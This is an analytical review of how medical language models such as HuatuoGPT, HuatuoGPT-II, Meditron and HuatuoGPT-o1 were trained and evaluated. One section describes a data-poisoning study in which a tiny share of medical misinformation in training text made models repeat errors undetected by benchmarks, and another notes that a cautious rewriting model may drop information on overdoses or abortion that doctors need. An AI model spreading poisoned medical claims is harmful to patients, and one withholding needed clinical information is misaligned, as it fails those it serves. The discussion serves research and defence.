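After SFT, the developers used what they called reinforcement learning from mixed feedback, which was intended to reward replies that were as thorough as ChatGPT's and as clinically sound as a doctor's. The model wrote several replies to the same patient. ChatGPT then compared two of them, using the real doctor's reply as the "standard answer", and scored each from 1 to 10 for accuracy, conciseness and similarity to that answer.

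Language models used as judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so ChatGPT scored every pair of replies twice, in opposite orders. If, for example, it gave 8 to whichever reply came first and 7 to the other, the scores reflected the order rather than the replies, and the developers discarded the pair. They used only the pairs in which the same reply won both times to train a reward model, whose score for a reply is $r_{\text{RM}}$.

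Zhang and colleagues chose ChatGPT as the judge because human ranking takes so much time and labour. In the May version they called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which is arguably the more accurate name. Doctors did no scoring and contributed only the reference replies, which they had written earlier for patients.

During RL, the total reward for a reply is $r = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$, where the second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the model as it stood after SFT. A common way to estimate the second term is from the reply itself, as the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become since SFT. Suppose a reply scores 1.2 but is now 20 times as likely as before. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ its reward is $1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9$. A second reply that scores 1.0 and is no more likely than before keeps its full 1.0 and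 wins. The penalty makes it harder for the model to drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. ($\lambda$ was 0.05 in the May version and started at 0.1 in the published one, which also used a larger starting model, a LLaMA with 13 billion parameters and extra pre-training in Chinese.)

### HuatuoGPT against ChatGPT

The single-turn test used 100 questions that people had typed into a search engine, ten for each of ten purposes, such as asking about a treatment or its cost. The multi-turn test used 100 patient cases from MedDialog, five from each of 20 hospital departments. ChatGPT played the patient and consulted each model. GPT-4 then compared the outputs of two models and chose the better model, based on whether it spoke like a doctor, asked about symptoms and gave reliable advice. Three doctors also compared outputs blind for all 100 questions and 50 of the cases.

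On single questions, GPT-4 preferred HuatuoGPT's answer 47 times and ChatGPT's 32 times, with 21 ties. The doctors saw almost no difference, with 35 wins for HuatuoGPT, 33 for ChatGPT and 32 ties. In the longer consultations, both favoured HuatuoGPT, GPT-4 by 62 to 32 and the doctors by 27 to 15. The doctors' result for consultations is suggestive but not conclusive, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. The doctors clearly preferred GPT-4's answers to HuatuoGPT's on single questions, by 54 to 22.

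The doctors can't have spent long reading each pair of consultations and checking the prescriptions. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 200 yuan an hour and a total of 800 yuan, and their tables contain 800 verdicts from doctors across all the models. That works out to an average of 18 seconds per verdict if the 800 yuan covered the whole panel, or 54 seconds if each doctor received 800 yuan.

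GPT-4 has other weaknesses as a judge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that no one had studied how well it agreed with expert doctors. Its criteria were also close to the qualities training was meant to produce, and the multi-turn cases came from the same collection as the doctors' dialogues in the training data. This gives HuatuoGPT some advantage over ChatGPT. It matters less when comparing versions of HuatuoGPT, though those trained on doctors' dialogues would still benefit.

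### The ablation and the argument from collapse

An ablation leaves out one ingredient at a time to find out what each contributes. Zhang and colleagues trained three more versions of HuatuoGPT and had GPT-4 compare each with ChatGPT. The table gives the win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version of HuatuoGPT | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.575 | 0.66 |
| Without RL | 0.505 | 0.645 |
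| Distilled data only | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Doctors' data only | 0.385 | 0.64 |

(The vote counts elsewhere in the paper put the full model's multi-turn rate at 0.65.)

The version trained only on distilled data scored slightly below ChatGPT on both tests, about as expected of an imperfect copy. The version trained only on doctors' data did poorly on single questions but well in consultations. Even without RL, the version trained on both did at least as well on each test as the better of the other two, which is good evidence that the sources complement each other.

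Some gaps in the table are more reliable than others. With 100 questions, each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 7. The 21-point gap between doctors' data and distilled data in consultations is three times that size. The amount of data can't explain it either, because the doctors' set was smaller. The gains from RL, 7 points on single questions and 1.5 in consultations, could easily be noise.

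The sample replies also seem inconsistent with the explanation of what RL did. Zhang and colleagues write that the version without RL asked patients no further questions, perhaps because ChatGPT's data outweighed the doctors', and that RL restored this behaviour. Yet in their sample replies to a patient with diarrhoea, the version without RL asks five questions, while the version with only doctors' data, which they describe as inclined to ask, asks none. This is weak evidence because it is a single example, but it is the only one they print for this comparison.

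A more basic limitation of the ablation as a test of model collapse is that it covers only one round of training, whereas collapse builds up over several. To test whether doctors' text prevents collapse, a team would have to train a student on ChatGPT's output, have that student write the training set for a new student, and continue for several generations. They would do this with and without the doctors' text, and count how many rare diagnoses the model still produced at each generation. Zhang and colleagues didn't count rare diagnoses in their single round.

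The distilled-only version probably did poorly in consultations because it copied a fault of ChatGPT, which seldom asked patients questions unless told to. This is a simpler explanation than model collapse, in which the student loses something its teacher had. On single questions, where ChatGPT was a better model to copy, the distilled-only version beat the version trained only on doctors' data by 8.5 points, though that gap is within the range of noise.

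Zhang and colleagues measured one narrow kind of diversity, the proportion of different words in a model's answers. On questions from Huatuo-26M, it was 0.74 for the full HuatuoGPT, 0.69 for ChatGPT, and 0.51 for T5, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned on the answers in that collection. Training on human answers evidently doesn't guarantee varied wording, although the comparison is loose because the models differ. Zhang and colleagues don't report the figure for the distilled-only version, which is the one that would bear on collapse.

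A stronger argument for the mixture than the ablation is that real patients' cases could slow collapse. Collapse typically affects rare cases first, and real patients should bring uncommon complaints at a rate closer to the true one. The rewriting weakens this argument, because a language model that smooths out an unusual reply could remove the detail that made the case useful.

### How good are doctors' replies?

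Zhang and colleagues regarded accuracy and professionalism as the main strengths of doctors' data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked the accuracy in a revised version of *Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset* by having three licensed physicians review 100 answers from each of the collection's sources. The physicians found 88% of the encyclopedia answers accurate, 79% of those from medical databases, and 71% of those from online doctors. With a sample of this size, the true rate for online doctors could be anywhere from about 61% to 80%, and even 80% is lower than one would want in a student's reference answers.

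The HuatuoGPT paper's example of doctors' single answers is itself faulty. A patient with diabetes and a blood pressure of 160/90 asks which drug to take. The doctor recommends enalapril and metformin, then adds that metformin prevents cancer and prolongs life, which trials have not established.

Some of the errors come from the setting. Li and colleagues point out that patients may leave out important facts, and a doctor who answers a single message cannot ask for them. The lack of a physical examination may matter less than it seems. *Influence of E-consultation on the Intention of First-Visit Patients* cites several studies that found online diagnosis about as accurate as face-to-face diagnosis for common and chronic diseases. It also notes that online doctors in China are not allowed to diagnose patients on a first visit, though they can give them information about diseases. A vague reply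 in the data may therefore reflect the law rather than the doctor's uncertainty, and a student model cannot distinguish the two.

In more recent comparisons, doctors' replies have generally scored below those of strong general models:

- In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), 16 physicians rated replies to 85 patient cases without knowing who had written them. Physicians' replies averaged 4.33 out of 6, less than those of every AI system in the test.
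- In a similar study of diabetes counselling, *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), the model's replies averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.58. The clinicians' scores also varied more.
- On HealthBench Professional, physicians' replies scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version for clinicians.

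The physicians in the last comparison had unlimited time and internet access, so haste can't fully explain their lower score. The marking may favour a model's style. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* asked its physicians to rate completeness as well as accuracy, and the diabetes study included empathy and clarity. A busy doctor who writes two correct sentences loses points for completeness, empathy and clarity. Automated scores can also exaggerate differences. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, they put two of the models 0.70 points apart on completeness, while the blinded physicians put them 0.08 apart.

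These results change the argument for using doctors' data. In 2023 the teacher model rarely asked questions, and doctors' text supplied examples of asking them. Fine-tuning a strong model now on raw replies from a consultation website might well make its answers worse. However, the three comparisons scored only individual replies, and the benefit in the HuatuoGPT ablation appeared in whole consultations.

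Doctors also know things about their patients that a general model is unlikely to guess. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors answered patients' questions in several ways, including writing replies themselves and editing a language model's drafts. One doctor explained that a rural patient swims in borewells while a patient from the city uses a pool, so the same advice needs different words. The doctors typically shortened the drafts they edited, from an average of 356 characters to 264. The HuatuoGPT method did roughly the reverse, using a language model to lengthen doctors' replies. Shorter drafts were quicker to check, and one of the doctors' concerns was that long answers would overwhelm patients.

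Doctors' answers seem to add little exam knowledge, even after cleaning. Wang and colleagues reduced their 26 million pairs to 177,703, had ChatGPT polish the answers, and fine-tuned two existing medical models on them. A 7-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT gained about 3 points on two Chinese exam collections and essentially nothing on two others. DISC-MedLLM, a larger model, gained 4 to 7 points on each of the four. Neither model improved much, if at all, on consultation questions about complex medical records.

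### Cost, privacy and the loss of rare questions

The cost of doctors' time is enough to explain why developers collect old replies instead of commissioning new ones. At the 200 yuan an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid, and assuming five minutes per answer, writing new versions of the 69,768 single answers would take about 5,800 hours and cost nearly 1.2 million yuan. This estimate excludes the dialogues, which need a patient as well as a doctor.

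Existing consultations are easy to copy but contain people's medical histories, and He and colleagues named privacy as the reason such data are so hard to obtain. For the online consultations in Huatuo-26M, Wang and colleagues published only the questions and links to the original pages. They share the full text with researchers who sign an agreement to use it only for research. This protects patients and discourages commercial misuse, but it makes the data harder for others to inspect, especially once the links stop working. *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* (2024) gives confidentiality as a reason to have a model generate dialogues from clinical notes instead.

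Removing private and low-quality material can shrink a collection drastically:

- KaMed, another set of Chinese consultations, had more than 63,000 dialogues. The developers of *BP4ER* (2024) had about 32,000 left after filtering out those with privacy concerns.
- The team behind *MedDG* (2020) kept 17,864 of more than 100,000 dialogues about stomach and bowel complaints, after dropping those with fewer than 10 or more than 50 messages and any that contained images or sound.
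- For *MidMed* (2023), the developers kept only MedDialog conversations with more than four messages, because shorter ones were usually poor, and only from four departments. They were left with 9,000 out of 3.4 million.

Such filters also change what the data contain. The MedDG team searched for private information that included ages as well as telephone numbers and addresses, but a doctor needs a patient's age to judge how likely a disease is. Dropping every dialogue with an image presumably removes many cases in which the doctor needed to see something.

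The cleaning of Huatuo-26M had the most direct effect on rare cases. To build their smaller set, Wang and colleagues deleted every question that had fewer than 30 similar questions in the collection, as part of removing duplicates and noise. This probably removed a good deal of nonsense, but it would also remove a clear question about a rare disease, with a correct answer from a real doctor, if only 20 other patients had asked anything like it.

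## Continued pre-training on medical text and HuatuoGPT-II

The first HuatuoGPT was trained on about 226,000 medical questions and dialogues. Medical papers and textbooks contain far more text. Continued pre-training resumes next-word training on raw text, so developers can use these sources without first turning them into conversations. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023) argued in *PMC-LLaMA* that most earlier medical chat models lacked knowledge because their developers had tuned them on too little medical text.

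### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on medical text changes the same parameters that the model uses for everything else. As a model gets better at medicine, it can therefore get worse at conversation, arithmetic or following instructions. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that a stable average score can hide large losses on individual examples.

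A rough formula shows what the damage depends on. Let $L_G$ be the loss on general text, $\theta_0$ the starting model's parameters and $d$ the total change that medical training makes to them. General pre-training has already brought $L_G$ close to a minimum, so its slope at $\theta_0$ is nearly zero and

$$L_G(\theta_0+d)-L_G(\theta_0)\approx \tfrac12\, d^{\top}H d$$

where the matrix $H$ records how sharply the general loss curves in each direction. If every parameter moves twice as far, the damage is about four times as great. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects how far the parameters move for a given amount of text. A low rate limits forgetting but also slows down the learning of medicine. Wu and colleagues used $2\times10^{-5}$. For Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama 2, the developers used $3\times10^{-4}$ with 7 billion parameters and half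 that with 70 billion. The two projects differ in too many other ways to show which choice was better.

The most common defence against forgetting is replay, which mixes general text into the medical corpus. A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows why a little general text may be enough. Both parameters start at zero, the general loss is $\tfrac12 b^2$, and the medical loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$. Training on medical text alone moves both parameters to 0.5, which raises the general loss from 0 to 0.125. If the mixture contains any general text, the best solution is $a=1$, $b=0$, where both losses are zero.

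This works only if some setting of the parameters suits both kinds of text. Suppose instead that the model has one parameter, and that the loss is lowest at 0 for general text and at 1 for medical text. If the two losses are equally curved and 1% of the training text is general, the parameter would settle at 0.99 and the model would lose nearly all its general ability.

Developers have mixed in very different shares of general text. It made up 1% of Meditron's corpus and 5% of each batch for PMC-LLaMA. *DACP* (2025), which adapted models to summarise phone calls, used 50 billion tokens, half of them general text. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes research on finding the best ratio for a given model and subject. Replay may even help with the new subject. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites an experiment in which replay made training on the target task up to twice as data-efficient.

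### PMC-LLaMA, Meditron and Me-LLaMA

These three projects from 2023 and 2024 all started from Meta's open models, but trained them on different medical text.

| Model | Largest version | Text for continued pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA | 13 billion parameters | 4.8 million papers (75 billion tokens), 30,000 textbooks (4 billion tokens), some general text |
| Meditron | 70 billion | Papers, abstracts and guidelines, with 1% general text (48.1 billion tokens in all) |
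| Me-LLaMA | 70 billion | Papers, abstracts, hospital notes and general text (129 billion tokens in all) |

PMC-LLaMA is named after PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, but it was trained mostly on textbooks. Wu and colleagues thought books cover the fundamentals better, so they filled each batch with books, papers and general text in the ratio 15:4:1. They went through the books five times, or about 20 billion tokens. At that ratio, training would have used only about 5 billion tokens from papers, or 7% of the paper tokens the team had collected.

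To measure the effect, they fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on exam questions, with and without first training them on medical text. Training on papers alone raised accuracy from 44.54% to 44.70% on MedQA, a difference of two questions out of 1,273, and from 48.51% to 50.54% on MedMCQA. Adding books brought the total gains to 1.02 points on MedQA and 2.94 on MedMCQA, and only the second of these is clearly larger than sampling error.

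In *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) also collected 46,469 clinical guidelines from 16 sources, including the World Health Organization and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Guidelines give clinicians instructions, whereas a research paper usually reports one finding. Guidelines are scarce, and made up only about 0.2% of the training tokens.

Before any fine-tuning, the smaller Meditron averaged 42.8% on five medical tests, compared with 38.6% for Llama 2. Almost all of this gain came from PubMedQA, in which the model answers a yes, no or maybe question about a research abstract. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the smaller Meditron scored slightly lower than Llama 2. The 70-billion-parameter version improved on all five tests, raising the average from 60.8% to 63.3%. This improvement came late in training, since after 31 billion tokens the model still scored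 below Llama 2 on every test except PubMedQA.

Hernández Cano and colleagues also compared several data mixtures on the smaller model, then fine-tuned it for each exam. With papers alone, the average over four tests was 54.6%. Adding 400 million tokens of general text raised it to 56.2%, mostly because of MedMCQA. This supports replay, but all four tests were medical, so they don't show how much general ability replay preserved. Adding guidelines and millions of abstracts raised the average to 58.9%. Essentially all of that gain came from PubMedQA, which uses the same kind of text as the added abstracts.

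In another mixture they removed retracted papers, preprints and animal studies, and repeated papers that scored well on criteria such as recency and citations. It averaged 54.7%, which they judged weaker than papers with replay, so they didn't adopt it. However, this mixture contained no replay, and it did as well as unfiltered papers without replay. They acknowledged that it might have benefits their tests could not measure, such as text closer to clinical practice.

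Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Me-LLaMA*, added notes about real patients to the training text. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) lists the sources as PubMed papers, PubMed abstracts, and three sets of notes from MIMIC, the Boston hospital collection. The notes give the model practice with the abbreviations and fragments that clinicians write. They also make the model harder to share, and its users must sign a data use agreement. An earlier version of *Me-LLaMA*, titled *Me LLaMA* (2024), reports that the chat models, fine-tuned on 214,000 instructions, diagnosed complex cases about as well as ChatGPT and GPT-4. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the notes from that of the other training.

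### Continued pre-training in 2026

Some developers still use this stage, especially for languages other than English. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) describe DeFineMed, a family of German medical models they built. Their motive was similar to that of the first HuatuoGPT's developers, since German hospitals need models small enough to run on their own machines.

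A language model labeled 260,000 German web pages as medical or not, and a small classifier trained on those labels then picked 7.3 million medical pages out of 428 million. The classifier found about 80% of the medical pages in a test set. Three models were then trained on the selected pages, which contained 5.1 billion words.

These models had already learned to follow instructions, and lost some of that ability in the process. To restore it, Doll and colleagues merged each trained model with its own starting model. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of parameters and $\Omega$ is the angle between them, the merged set is

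$$\theta(t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_A+\frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_B$$

The interpolation gives the starting model at $t=0$ and the medical model at $t=1$. Between them, it follows an arc rather than a straight line, which keeps the overall size of the parameters from shrinking. Merging requires no further training.

| Starting model | German medical exams, before | After medical text | After merging |
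|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

The weaker models gained more. In head-to-head comparisons of written answers judged by GPT-4.1-mini, the merged Qwen model beat its starting model 66% of the time. The 24-billion-parameter model did worse than its starting model, despite its higher exam scores. Merging failed badly for Mistral-7B, with GPT-4.1 flagging mixed languages in 207 of the merged model's 216 answers, up from 12 before adaptation.

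Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) then used the same corpus in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* to study when the gains appear. They trained eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested each at 18 points during training. A judge's preference for the models' answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. The estimates are imprecise ($p=0.06$), but scores for separate qualities fit the same pattern, with clarity and helpfulness levelling off early and factual accuracy rising until the end. On a German version of HealthBench, only two of the eight models finished above their starting scores.

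A model can therefore pick up a medical style from raw text before it picks up the facts, so a developer who stops training when the answers sound right may stop too soon. Gudibande and colleagues found something similar in models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Doll and colleagues found no catastrophic forgetting on general tests after merging. They suggested that letting a model look up trusted medical sources would probably help more than further pre-training where factual precision matters most.

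### How HuatuoGPT-II merged the two stages

Chen and colleagues thought the usual two stages made forgetting worse. The data change abruptly twice, first from general text to medical text and then to questions and answers. Each stage also needs its own learning rate and other settings. For HuatuoGPT-II, they converted all the data to the same form so that one stage would be enough.

They started with 1.1 terabytes of Chinese and English text, and prepared it in four steps:

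1. A program kept text with a high density of words from medical dictionaries.
2. It split this text into short passages of whole sentences.
3. A classifier, trained on problem passages that ChatGPT had picked out, removed poor text and medical advertising.
4. Another program compared the passages' meanings and removed near-duplicates.

This left 5,252,894 passages. ChatGPT then wrote a Chinese question that each passage could answer. In a second request, it received the question and the passage and wrote a detailed answer in Chinese, without revealing that it had a reference text. The resulting question-answer pairs look just like the fine-tuning data, GPT-4's answers to patients' questions. Chen and colleagues also added general conversations with ChatGPT so that the model could handle more than one turn.

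They wanted the model to learn medical knowledge first and then move gradually to patients' questions. Every data source $i$ therefore has a priority $K_i$. If $n_i$ items from that source remain unused, the next item comes from it with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{n_i\,\beta^{K_i}}{\sum_j n_j\,\beta^{K_j}}$$

With $\beta=1$, the priorities have no effect and the data are simply mixed. A very large $\beta$ makes training nearly sequential, with one source finished before the next begins. (Chen and colleagues label plain mixing $\beta=0$, which doesn't match their formula.)

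The formula implies a simple relation between sources. On average, each source shrinks at a rate proportional to $n_i\beta^{K_i}$. If $f_i$ is the fraction of source $i$ still unused, then

$$f_i = f_j^{\,\beta^{K_i-K_j}}$$

With 900 knowledge items, 100 patient questions, priorities that differ by one, and $\beta=2$ (the value used for HuatuoGPT-II), the probability that the first item is a knowledge item is $1800/1900$, or 95%. When half the patient questions remain, a quarter of the knowledge items remain, and the probability is 90%. When 10 patient questions remain, about 9 knowledge items remain, and the probability is 64%. Plain mixing would keep it at about 90% throughout.

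Web pages had the highest priority, followed by research literature, encyclopedias, books and finally the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues intended the four corpus sources to run from lower to higher quality. They based the order on how often LLaMA's developers had repeated each kind of text, then moved books later on the advice of medical experts. In their tests, plain mixing and very large values of $\beta$ both gave much worse results than values near 2.

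The starting models were Baichuan2-7B-Base and Baichuan2-13B-Base, two open Chinese models. Training went through the rewritten corpus three times and the patients' questions once. Training the smaller model took about four days on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

### What HuatuoGPT-II achieved

HuatuoGPT-II did best on Chinese medicine. On CMExam, a collection of Chinese medical exam questions, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 69.0%, compared with 46.5% for ChatGPT. On the American MedQA questions, HuatuoGPT-II scored 45.7%, below ChatGPT's 52.2%.

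To rule out memorised answers, Chen and colleagues tested the models on the Chinese pharmacist licensing exam of 21 October 2023, held two weeks after they stopped collecting data. Across the exam's two tracks, HuatuoGPT-II averaged 52.3 points and GPT-4 averaged 48.1. GPT-4 scored higher in ordinary pharmacy (57.3 to 52.9) but much lower in traditional Chinese medicine (38.8 to 51.6).

Licensed physicians also compared responses from the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-II and GPT-4, without knowing which model wrote which. On single questions, they preferred HuatuoGPT-II in 38% of cases and GPT-4 in 24%, and called the rest ties. In consultations with a simulated patient, they preferred HuatuoGPT-II in 53% of cases and GPT-4 in 30%. Each model gave only two replies per consultation, so it had little chance to take a full history.

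GPT-4 wrote the answers used to fine-tune HuatuoGPT-II, yet HuatuoGPT-II outperformed it on many Chinese questions. Chen and colleagues credit the medical corpus. In one of their examples, a question referred to OxyContin by its Chinese name. GPT-4 confused the drug with Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic flu remedy made from duck liver and heart, while HuatuoGPT-II correctly described it as a strong opioid with a risk of addiction.

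A small experiment supports their explanation. They trained a model on one-fortieth of the data, then added 120,000 more pairs, either from the corpus or with answers from GPT-4. The corpus pairs raised its score on the traditional-medicine exam from 37.7 to 40.2, while the GPT-4 pairs lowered it to 35.7. Scores on the pharmacy exam moved in the same directions, but by less.

### One stage or rewritten text

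Chen and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage training in two other domains, both times starting from Baichuan2-7B-Base. The corpus for MedQA was 156,960 passages from the collection's English textbooks. The corpus for CaseHOLD, a test of American case law, was 141,342 legal documents.

| Test | Two stages | One stage |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | 46.2% | 48.6% |
| CaseHOLD | 41.8% | 43.6% |

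They give no uncertainty for these figures. If we treat the two scores in each row as independent, the gain is 1.2 standard errors on MedQA and 1.6 on CaseHOLD. Neither gain is convincing alone, but together they are reasonable evidence of a small advantage. A second training run with a different random order might still shift the scores.

A more serious problem is that the method changes two things at once, the number of stages and the text itself. Another experiment partly separates them, using 5% of the Chinese data:

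| Training | CMExam | Pharmacy exam | Traditional medicine exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, original text | 50.5 | 38.8 | 38.3 |
| One stage, original text | 49.3 | 37.2 | 35.6 |
| One stage, rewritten text | 53.4 | 39.7 | 40.2 |

With the original text, one-stage training did worse than two-stage training on every test. It did better only with the rewritten text, so rewriting seems to matter more than merging the stages. Chen and colleagues did not report a two-stage run with rewritten text, which might have done just as well.

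The rewriting doesn't need a strong teacher. In one test, Baichuan2-7B-Chat, the chat-tuned version of the starting model, rewrote 5% of the corpus and then trained on its own output. It scored 48.3 on CMExam, compared with 40.5 after two-stage training on the original text. However, the same model had scored 50.5 in the main comparison, before any medical training. If the test conditions were the same, both methods lowered its score, though rewriting lowered it less.

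### What rewriting does to facts and hedges

Chen and colleagues say that ChatGPT refined the text, while the medical knowledge came from the corpus. But ChatGPT also chose which question to ask about each passage, and its answer may omit details that don't bear on that question. The researchers also instructed it to avoid content that might raise ethical concerns. A cautious model might therefore omit information about overdoses or abortion that doctors need.

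Two printed examples show what can survive rewriting. The first comes from a textbook passage on Alzheimer's disease, which states that most patients are in their sixties or older and that a relatively small number have been in their late fifties or younger. The rewritten answer keeps both groups, although it changes "late fifties" to "fifties". The question matches the passage poorly, because it asks for the main clinical and pathological features of the disease, while the printed part of the answer covers how common the disease is and whom it affects.

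The second example, by Baichuan2-7B-Chat, is less careful. The source is a research paper on changes in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, in people with chronic hives. The paper opens by describing the brain's role in itching as well known, followed by a "but" about chronic itch. The rewritten answer states that these changes "do exist" and that "studies have shown" the striatum plays a key role in itching, although the source is a single paper. Both texts are abridged in print, so the full answer might include a qualification, but a student model trained on many such answers would learn to present preliminary findings as settled.

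Two examples can't establish how often this happens. The effect on rare diseases could be good or bad. Removing near-duplicates reduces the dominance of common topics, and generating one question per passage gives a rare disease with its own passage its own training item. A rare exception mentioned in the last sentence of a passage about a common disease is more likely to be lost.

Chen and colleagues did check the answers against their sources, in two ways. When the passage and the answer were in the same language, a program compared the sets of words they contained, $A$ and $B$, using the Jaccard similarity:

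$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For English passages with Chinese answers, HuatuoGPT-II used human judgements to train a language model to detect answers that strayed from the passage. ChatGPT rewrote any answer that failed a check. The paper doesn't report how many answers failed or how often the checks were wrong.

These checks can catch an answer that ignores its source, but word overlap is a weak test of accuracy. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is not safe in pregnancy" share six of their seven distinct words, a similarity of 0.86. Dropping one rare exception from a long passage would barely change the score. A stronger test would have clinicians list the facts, exceptions and expressions of doubt in a sample of passages, then count how many appear in the answers.

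### False medical text in the corpus

An answer can also be faithful to a source that is wrong. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this by replacing 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet on the benchmarks developers commonly use for medical models, they scored as well as models trained on clean text.

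False text that makes up one token in 100,000 is very hard to find by inspection. If false passages were that rare, a reviewer who read 10,000 random passages would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Exam scores don't help either, since an exam may not cover the false claims. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance cannot serve as the primary safety signal, and recommends that developers and health systems test for misinformation directly.

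Alber and colleagues tested a defence that compares the medical claims in a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph and flags those the graph doesn't support. It doesn't change the training data. The method caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. Together these figures imply that roughly one in five flags fell on harmless content. The defence also depends on the graph's accuracy, so errors like the one in BenTsao's entry for metformin would weaken it.

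The checks for HuatuoGPT-II could make false text harder to remove. If ChatGPT corrected a false claim in a passage, its answer would differ from the passage. The program might then reject that answer and make ChatGPT write another that is closer to the passage.

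## Reinforcement learning on medical questions with checkable answers

SFT penalizes a model for departing from the reference text, even when its reasoning is sound and reaches the same diagnosis, and rewards it for copying the text's mistakes. This is true whether the text comes from doctors, ChatGPT or a rewritten textbook. With a verifiable reward, the model can instead reason in any way that reaches the known answer, and nobody has to write out the reasoning.

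OpenAI's o1 model made this approach attractive in 2024 because it solved hard problems better by writing a long chain of reasoning before its answer. OpenAI did not disclose its method, and most attempts to reproduce it dealt with mathematics, where a program can check the result. In December 2024, Chen and colleagues tried it in medicine with HuatuoGPT-o1. *Med-RLVR* (2025) suggests that the reward alone can produce some reasoning. A base model with 3 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice medical questions without any reasoning to copy, still began to write out its reasoning. It matched supervised fine-tuning on familiar kinds of question and scored 8 points higher on unfamiliar ones.

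### Turning exam items into open questions

Chen and colleagues started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training portions of MedQA and MedMCQA, and prepared them in four steps:

1. They discarded short questions and any that three small general models all answered correctly.
2. They removed questions that asked for an incorrect option or had several right answers.
3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rejected those that were still too simple or ambiguous, or that would not work without their options.
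4. GPT-4o rewrote the rest as open questions, each with a short reference answer.

This left 40,000 questions. One describes a 51-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, an irregular heartbeat and an enlarged, weakly pumping heart, and asks for the most likely cause of his heart condition. The reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", a persistent fast rhythm that starts in the upper part of the heart.

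Without options, a model is unlikely to guess the answer, but its response is also harder to mark. The man's ECG has the typical signs of atrial fibrillation, which is one kind of supraventricular tachycardia. A model that answered "long-standing rapid atrial fibrillation" would arguably be right, but a program that searched for the reference phrase would mark it wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as a verifier. It received the model's response and the reference answer, and returned "True" or "False".

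In samples checked by hand, 96.5% of these verdicts were correct in the first training stage and 94.5% in the second. Searching for the exact answer was correct only 70.5% and 74.5% of the time, respectively. A cheaper verifier with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 verdicts, was more than 90% accurate.

### Search, SFT and then RL

Half of the 40,000 questions went into SFT. GPT-4o reasoned through each one and gave an answer. If the verifier rejected the answer, a program randomly picked one of four instructions for revising it: try a new approach, return to an earlier step, check the current reasoning, or criticise and correct it. After three failed revisions the search started again, and after three failed searches the team dropped the question.

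GPT-4o then rewrote each successful path, including its mistakes, as a continuous train of thought with words such as "hmm" and "wait", and added a formal answer. Training on these texts taught two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to reason at length and change course before answering.

In the RL stage, the models wrote their own reasoning for the other 20,000 questions. A correct answer received a reward of 1, an incorrect one 0.1, and a response that skipped the reasoning 0. The 0.1 rewards the model for reasoning before it answers, even when the answer is wrong. The usual penalty for drift had a weight of 0.03.

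Errors by the verifier weaken this signal. Suppose it misjudges right and wrong answers equally often, with probability $e$. A right answer then earns $1-0.9e$ on average and a wrong one $0.1+0.9e$, so the gap between them is

$$0.9\,(1-2e)$$

GPT-4o's error rate of 5.5% shrinks the gap from 0.90 to 0.80, while exact matching's error rate of 25.5% would shrink it to 0.44. Random errors at these rates slow learning but don't reverse it. Systematic errors are more dangerous because RL will reinforce any kind of wrong answer that the verifier regularly accepts.

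### What long reasoning and RL each added

Chen and colleagues trained several variants of the smaller model. The table gives the average accuracy over five tests. Three are medical tests, and the other two are the relevant parts of general science exams.

| Content of the SFT data | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam questions and correct options | 58.2% | not tested |
| Final answers without reasoning | 61.2% | 62.2% |
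| Short reasoning | 61.0% | 63.6% |
| Long reasoning from the search | 63.0% | 66.6% |

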